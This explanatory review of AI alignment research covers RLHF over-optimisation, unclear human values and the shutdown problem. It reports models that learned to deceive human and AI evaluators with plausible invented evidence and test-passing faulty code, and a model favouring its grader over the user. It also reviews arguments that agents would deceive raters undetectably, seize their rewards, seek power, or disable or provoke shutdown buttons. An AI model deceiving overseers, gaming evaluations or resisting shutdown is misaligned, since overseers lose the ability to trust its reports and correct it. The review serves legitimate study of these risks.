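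Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

On the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from public chatbot ratings. After training, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

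The trained models were better at making wrong answers look right. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for a wrong choice were often inconsistent, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and it made up plausible statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. Evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones.

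The models were small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues did not vary how much time or skill the evaluators had. Still, the experiment shows why human error is a hard kind of proxy error to detect. If a model exploits a quirk that only the reward model has, for example by writing gibberish that scores well, a developer can see the problem by reading a few outputs, but a model that exploits a weakness people share can fool the developer too. OpenAI's process had this flaw in April 2025, when the company let trial users' approval of the new GPT-4o outweigh the concerns of expert testers, who had said the model "felt" slightly off. But those testers were also using human judgment, and they had noticed something that the automated tests missed.

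### Which limits could better practice remove?

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They call the distinction soft and admit that some cases are marginal.

Developers can reduce mistakes from haste or inattention by paying for more time and more careful checking. They can also reduce biases that come from choosing an unrepresentative group of raters, and problems caused by what raters can see. In one experiment, people rated a simulated robotic hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A second viewing angle would probably have revealed this.

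Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot evaluate some tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time. They cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, since a reward based on approval reinforces whatever wins approval. The failures in Wen's experiment probably belong to both groups. Longer sessions might have caught many of the bad programs, but a more capable model could write faulty code that passes a longer inspection.

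Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" to mean fundamental to RLHF, so not every problem they call fundamental is specific to people. For example, they include reward models that generalise badly even from correct labels, which is a problem of training networks. A program that judged the robotic hand from the same flat image could also make the same mistake as the human raters.

### Managing what the raters see

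The model in Wen's experiment could stumble on effective tricks without knowing anything about its evaluators. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considers a model that does know about them. She imagines a company that trains a single model on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgment. To do well, the model needs a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans. That understanding comes to include its own training and the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra compares the model to a student who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay grades.

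If raters make systematic errors, deceiving them will sometimes get a higher reward than honesty. If a model understands this and training pushes it towards the highest reward, it will behave well when raters can detect deception and deceive them when they can't. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Penalising only the deceptions that raters discover leaves the model with an incentive to deceive them in ways they won't notice.

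Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training scales to systems that can do frontier science on their own, and that companies take only basic precautions. Cotra makes the first and third assumptions to simplify the discussion, not out of a belief that they are true. The essay then argues that such a model would eventually try to seize control of its rewards. This step depends on more general claims about power-seeking.

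Shapira's measurements give some support to the objection that honesty is usually rewarded, since correction received more reward than agreement on most prompts. But Cotra's argument requires only that deception is rewarded in some situations and that the model can recognise them. The harder question is whether training produces a model that pursues reward itself or one that learned to be honest because honesty was nearly always the better policy. Wen's results are evidence that the incentive to deceive exists, but they reveal little about whether a model would knowingly exploit it. The experiment in which OpenAI's o3 came to favour its grading program over the user comes closer to showing that, and it involved no human rater.

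### Would a different judge make the same mistakes?

If fallible judgment is enough to cause over-optimisation, it should also occur when a fallible machine replaces the human rater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each answer was right. The reward depended only on that verdict, and the researchers used the true answers separately to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy eventually fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. As in Gao's experiment, over-optimisation occurred without a human rater.

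Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned reward by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because it wrote at length and the judge favoured long critiques.

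That bias resembles a human one. AI judges are themselves products of human data, and using them in place of human raters keeps some of the human weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between pairs of answers and then tried to change their minds. Most of them noticed when Wu calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, but under explicit social pressure the typical model gave up its real choice about 91% of the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against AI judges learned deceptive answers that also earned high scores from a stronger judge that was not used in the training.

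Confidence, flattery and social pressure have no effect on a proof checker or a test suite. They can sway only a judge that is human or trained on human data, so this problem is data-dependent. The underlying problem, that models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training, is goal-dependent, like the boat's pursuit of points.

The two can be hard to separate in practice, as the programming half of Wen's experiment shows. Instead of using human ratings, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests. The model learned to write code that passed this crude check, and the same code fooled people, who were checking in much the same way. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's programs and answers improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far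 less often.

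## Can an AI be given human values without data about humans?

Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because each of their tasks had a known answer, but we have no answer key for what people want. AlphaZero could learn chess from the rules alone because the rules decide who wins. A system that knew only mathematics and physics couldn't work out how much privacy people want, or whether they would accept a longer commute for a quieter street. These are facts about people, so the system needs some way to get them.

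*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers two ways to bring a system's actions into line with human values. Developers could supply a broad set of values, with rules for ranking them when they conflict, or they could build an artificial moral agent, a system that reasons about right and wrong for itself. The paper doubts that the second option is realistic, and warns that such an agent's values might still differ from ours. Building the agent seems to need less information about people, but someone would still have to compare its values with what people value to find out whether they differed.

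A programmer can write this information down instead of having the AI learn it from human data, as Stockfish's programmers wrote down what makes a chess position good. Whether that could work for human values depends on how much the programmer would have to write.

### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a genie to illustrate the difficulty of specifying human values. Your mother is inside a burning building, and when you wish for her to be farther from its centre, the genie throws her out. If you add that she must survive, she might still be left with terrible burns. As Barnett (2023) recounts in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky concluded that a full description of the judgments you would make is finite but not small. This complexity-of-value thesis implies that no short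 formula, such as "maximise happiness", captures what people want.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* adds that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one very enjoyable experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the right feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, would have the feeling of helping a friend without actually helping anyone.

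Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system could keep learning without human-like boredom, because most goals call for only a limited amount of exploration, after which the system does best by repeating the best option it has found. Human boredom makes people want novelty for its own sake, which he sees as a quirk of our evolution.

These thought experiments concern a system powerful enough to reshape the world to fit its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the same conclusion under a similar assumption, since their robot sacrifices whatever its goal omits. The researcher Katja Grace has objected that Yudkowsky's examples cover only one kind of small error, deleting a whole value, so they don't show that a goal with every value slightly wrong would be just as bad.

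Even if value isn't fragile, its complexity is a good reason not to write it out by hand. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes compares the task to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write a rule that does this well, but a system can learn to do it from examples. Barnett thinks the complexity argument shows little more than that we shouldn't specify values by hand. Human data removes the need to do so, and an AI built without it would face that difficulty again.

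Paul de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample. For example, hardly anyone has had to choose how to use another planet.

### Tying a goal to the right concepts

Any goal relies on concepts, and a system that learns may replace the concepts it started with. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the system's model of what exists. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the system switches to a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer use that goal to work out what to do.

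De Blanc worked through a simple version of the problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor actually has five positions.

De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the two models, which gives the probability that each new position corresponds to each old one. It selects for translations that let each model predict what happens in the other, including what the agent would see. The best one it found matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions, so the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. If the designer had instead valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would give the five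 new ones values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. But the reward signal would then be a proxy for the intended goal, and the system might learn to manipulate it.

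An ontological crisis doesn't require human data or a complicated goal, since even a goal about temperature can cause one. Human values add a further difficulty, which John Wentworth calls *The Pointers Problem*. People's values depend on latent variables, which they believe in but don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one with a genocide quietly taking place in an obscure country, and asks which is better. Unless the pictures draw attention to the genocide, the person will probably rank the worlds about equally, even though they prefer the one without it.

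*The pointers problem distilled* warns that an AI guided only by such rankings would optimise people's estimates of how good a world is, so suffering that nobody could see would not count. The AI's goal should refer to the suffering itself. But "suffering" is a concept in a person's model of the world, and the AI's model may have no exact match for it. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, says this mismatch matters because of Goodhart's law, since a system that optimises hard needs a very close match.

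### What behaviour leaves open

A designer who can't write down what people value might have the AI infer it by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain what a person does. But people make mistakes, so their actions don't always show what they want. Someone who misses a train may have misjudged the traffic or may not have wanted to go.

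Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The person's policy π specifies what they do in every situation. Any pair for which p(R) = π explains the person's behaviour perfectly.

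Suppose Alice always chooses tea over coffee and spoiled milk, and chooses coffee when there is no tea. One explanation is that she values tea at 1, coffee at 0 and spoiled milk at −10, and picks the best drink available. Another is that she values them at −1, 0 and 10, and always picks the worst. Both explanations predict the same choices, but an AI designed to help her would serve her spoiled milk if it used the second.

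This reversal always works. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Watching Alice for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour if the planner ignores it, as it would if Alice drank tea out of pure habit. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour and under which the AI falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

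When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for the perverse version of Alice needs only a couple more minus signs than the program for the sensible one, so this measure barely distinguishes them.

Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanations. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour. The claim that she always does exactly what she wants adds almost nothing to that. A sensible explanation needs more information about which of her choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human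 error would need numbers for every such bias.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex. One is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that the explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

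Their way around the result is to add assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they make mistakes. One common assumption is that people choose at random but are exponentially more likely to choose options they value more. The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF makes this assumption about choices between two answers. The assumption rules out the perverse Alice, but it leads an AI to mistake consistent errors for preferences. If someone who wants to quit smoking lights a cigarette every day, the AI will conclude that they want to smoke. Other researchers have built in specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated these together with the person's preferences.

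Looking at how someone makes a decision can also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think she will lose, given his confidence. An observer who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which, but only by correctly identifying what each part of her thinking represents.

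Asking Alice what she wants would be easier than inferring it from her other behaviour, but the AI would still have to interpret her answer, because she might always say the opposite of what she wants. To believe her, the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is sensible but can't be established by observation alone. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions of this kind. An AI needs those assumptions as well as a record of what people do.

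### Could an AI do without a model of people?

An AI may not need human values to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations can be quite unlike a person's, as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a chance to do something dangerous. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) calls for more research on advanced AI that doesn't model people, meaning it doesn't learn what they prefer or how they think.

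Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that good test results are stronger evidence of good work when the AI has not learned about people. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and its designs look good in tests on made-up cities. If the AI knows nothing about people, the designs probably look good because they are good, but if it has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted them to the reviewers' tastes. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score is better evidence of knowledge if the student studied the material instead of past exams. They admit that even with an AI that knows nothing about people, engineers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI will favour designs that fool them, but they expect this pressure to be weaker.

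Mistakes in building the AI could also do more damage if it models people. If a programmer reverses the sign of the goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences will work to frustrate them. Knowledge of human psychology would also help a faulty system hide its activity or manipulate its operators. And if an AI cared about what people value, an outsider could threaten those things to control it.

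Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is difficult to do without human models, since it is unclear how to get useful work from a system that lacks them. A superhuman theorem prover, for example, would not by itself bring about a future that people want. Nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it. Some tasks, such as transit design, are about people, and even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever wrote them. Finally, systems that imitate human thinking may perform better.

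Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the idea with Garrabrant in 2021. His main objection was that it would sacrifice human oversight of how a system reasons. To keep the system from learning much about them, people would have to judge only its results, since feedback on its reasoning would teach it about them. The system might then reach those results by reasoning that nobody would have approved. Shah also worried that a system far more intelligent than people, even if trained only on science, might start seeking more resources, learn about people quickly and turn against them, without ever having been taught to do what people want.

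Garrabrant answered that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should explore both. He also thought that a monitor might detect whether a system is thinking about people at all, which should be easier than distinguishing honest thoughts about them from manipulative ones. Shah agreed that it would be good to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but considered human oversight far more likely to succeed.

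### What language models changed

Developers have since taken the opposite approach and trained the most capable systems on vast amounts of human text, which has made it much easier to state a goal. Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and could express its judgments in words people can read. A developer could therefore use a language model as the function that scores outcomes by human values. People also often explain one another's wishes and mistakes in writing, so a model trained on human text probably learns many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone.

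Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they used to. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a highly intelligent system to predict human judgments easily. He thought the hard part was getting a system to want what people want, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. MIRI's agenda illustrates the difference between knowing a goal and adopting it with an analogy to evolution. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they still use contraception.

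Barnett accepts this distinction but says it leaves out a step between understanding values and pursuing them, which is producing a usable statement of them. He argues that MIRI's researchers had expected this step to be hard too. In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In Soares's later talk about filling a cauldron, a magical broom floods the room because its goal omits other things its owner cares about. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science.

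Soares doubts that the statement is good enough. He argues that a model's sensible answers to everyday dilemmas reveal little about what would happen if a powerful system pushed the model's idea of "moral" to an extreme. This is extremal Goodhart again, because developers have checked the proxy only in familiar situations. Another critic observed that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger would lack the context for the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and have access to all its information.

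Even with a perfect statement of human values, developers would still have to get the system to adopt those values. As a system's model of the world improves, every concept in it becomes easier to refer to, including bad targets such as "whatever people will approve of". Better understanding therefore doesn't ensure that training will select the right target.

Barnett later put more weight on what language models do than on what they know. They usually carry out a request as the user meant it, rather than following its wording to a destructive extreme like the genie or the broom. This is evidence against the old picture of a machine that rigidly pursues a badly worded goal, at least for current models in ordinary use.

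But a model's answers about values don't reliably predict how it will act. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four leading models on the same value conflicts, both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out as an agent. The models' priorities differed sharply between the two. A developer who asks a model which outcome is better therefore can't assume that the model will pursue that outcome when it carries out a task.

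## Would any goal-directed system seek power and resist shutdown?

A model that can describe human values well may still pursue something else. According to some of the oldest arguments about AI risk, the particular goal matters less than one might expect, because staying switched on and controlling more resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. These arguments don't involve training data, so if they are sound, a system that had never been trained on human text could have the same reasons to resist its operators as one trained on the internet.

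### Why different goals call for the same means

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is self-preservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even if the robot doesn't care about its own survival, it has a reason to prevent its destruction, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is destroyed.

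The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the general claim of instrumental convergence. He listed five aims that would help with a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping one's current goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. His orthogonality thesis adds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Together, the two claims imply that even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. For example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

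Sceptics replied that such fears project human instincts onto machines, which don't have to be given the will to live that evolution gave people. Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on instinct, but it is informal, so it can't show how many goals would lead a system to adopt these means, or under what conditions.

### Counting goals

Suppose an agent has two moves. The first leads to a single end state, and the second lets the agent choose among three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The second move gives access to three of them, so it is the best move three times in four. If the single end state is "switched off", the agent will usually avoid it, even though its goal doesn't mention survival.

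*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved more general results of this kind. It used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent's action sets the probabilities of the next state. It defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

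Their theorems cover every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states. If the options available after one move include a copy of those available after another, the first move is best under at least as many reassignments as the second. The paper's claim that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open refers to this count, so it doesn't depend on anyone picking goals at random.

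The shutdown result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown leaves an agent in one state for ever, while an agent that stays on can usually settle in many others, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In the paper's example, the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, including ones nothing like the game's real score.

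This depends on the agent giving enough weight to later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare the single end state with the junction, and random rewards would favour each equally often. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Their theorems cover only agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can observe completely, and real trained systems rarely act optimally.

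### Agents that fall short of optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that agents act optimally with retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0, it chooses to die. But there are six ways to assign the three values to the outcomes, and in four of them the agent chooses to survive. An agent that doesn't maximise anything can also tend to survive. For example, if its setting is a number from one to six and it runs into the ghost only when the number is one, it stays alive under five of the six settings. A "stubborn" agent that runs into the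 ghost whatever its settings shows no such tendency.

The same idea can apply to a training method. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may learn to stay in the first room. If the designer swaps the two values, a method that explores well will train an agent that leaves to fetch the sword. DQN, an early deep RL method, does not learn to leave the first room under any such reward, so swapping the values cannot retarget it.

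Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train systems for many different tasks. If so, power-seeking would become more common as capabilities grow. This would also explain why weak systems show little sign of power-seeking, since they can't learn the complicated steps needed to resist their designers.

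But Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. They also cite Turner's argument that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues that reward. The reward changes the network during training, but the network may aim for something else in new situations. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore applies its prediction to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

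### Why a shutdown button is hard to add

If most goals favour staying on, a designer could try to write an exception for shutdown into the goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined several ways to do this. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. The agent in their model should do its normal job until people press a button, and then shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any machines or programs it builds should obey the button too.

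The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does, but the right size for the second reward is hard to choose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press the button, uninterrupted work is worth 10 to the agent, and shutting down is worth c. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 5 + c/2. If it gives up 1 to disable the button, it is guaranteed 9, which is better when c is less than 8. If it can provoke people into pressing the button, it is guaranteed c, which is better when c is more than 10.

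With c at 9, this agent would leave the button alone. But if it then finds a way to make its work worth 20, it gains by disabling the button whenever c is below 18, so 9 is now much too low. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. If the agent can make a press less likely by giving up some reward, it gains by doing so when the shutdown reward is low enough, and if it can make a press more likely by giving up some reward, it gains by doing so when the shutdown reward is high enough.

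A more sophisticated approach keeps the two rewards equal automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's reward after a press is its shutdown reward plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

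correction(a) = E[work reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. Whatever the agent does, it now expects the same total whether or not people press the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. This removes the incentives in the example above but creates others.

In one of them, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected reward is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected reward given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so building the arm raises its expected reward to 10, and it does so. A more powerful agent could arrange to do something alarming whenever its plans went badly, so that people would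 shut it down.

The agent also has no reason to make the systems it creates obey shutdown commands. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when people press the button. This gap is serious because switching off one program achieves little if the others it has started keep running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too.

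Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still have an incentive to stop its programmers from changing its goal, so it would look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. This is another case of reward hacking, in which the penalty is the proxy.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues considered agents that maximise a utility function. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that weaker assumptions lead to similar trouble.

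The first theorem is that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause it. The conditions look modest. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, and it would rather have a higher chance of an outcome it prefers. Its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and don't depend on which other options are available. The theorem also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button and doesn't object to interfering as such. A further technical condition concerns gambles between outcomes the agent likes equally.

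This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time and discover zero to five facts. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it were indifferent between a short run with three facts and two long runs, one with three facts and one with four. It would then have to be indifferent between the two long runs, but it prefers four facts to three. So for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent finds equally good. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six, so it has a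 preference in at least 30. In each of those cases it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

The third theorem drops the assumption that interfering with shutdown requires no sacrifice. Suppose the agent would give up one fact today to discover two more tomorrow, so it prefers five facts today and seven tomorrow to six today and five tomorrow. Suppose it also prefers six today and five tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers five today and seven tomorrow to six today followed by shutdown, so it will sacrifice a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

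A designer who wants to be sure an agent will leave the button alone must therefore make the agent violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley considers completeness a promising one to drop. People often have no preference between two careers without being exactly indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. An agent could similarly prefer more facts to fewer for any given running time but have no preference between short and long runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, combined with uncertainty about what people want.

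### A robot that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed how uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how much the human would value an action it is considering. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

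Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for a human who knows the action's value, and who will allow it when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

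This gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting at once and waiting both yield 10. If there is also a 10% chance that the human will wrongly switch it off, waiting yields only 9, so the robot does better by bypassing the human.

Uncertainty makes the robot more tolerant of human mistakes. With the original odds, and a human who makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should wait if the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. This is sometimes the behaviour we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will disregard its operators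 in the same way.

A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. The model also assumes the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that five statistics determine what the robot will do.

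Soares and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that uncertainty is enough. A system might know that it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but not be sure what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Its designers' mistake was in the goal itself, which the system isn't uncertain about.

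This solution depends on information about people. The robot starts with beliefs about what people might want and treats a press of the switch as evidence about their preferences. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting, and in the example it would do better to switch itself off. As Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, the robot also needs an assumption about how well people's choices reflect their preferences. Human data can therefore help remove the incentive to disable the switch, even though that incentive can arise without it.

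### What do random goals tell us about real ones?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines what decision theory predicts about a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When the agent faces a single choice between two options, its desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one brings it far more resources. Patterns emerge when there are more options or later choices. In one example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. It will probably wait, because only one of its many possible plans takes the first prize. The same reasoning applies in the example with four end states.

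Gallow finds three general biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's desires and acts that allow more choices later. The bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with playing roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

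Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take a lot of time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire resources first.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of the thesis is true. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what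 it wants. The claim is more informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

A further objection to all the results about "most" goals is that developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that goals without a dangerous incentive may be hard to specify. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what an agent would do if we rearranged its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. For example, most random rearrangements of a doctor's preferences might not favour treating patients, but that is no reason to expect the doctor to stop treating them.

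Thornley's theorems avoid this objection because they apply to any agent that meets their conditions, however it acquired its preferences. But they don't show whether the agent will prefer to be shut down or to keep running. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem.

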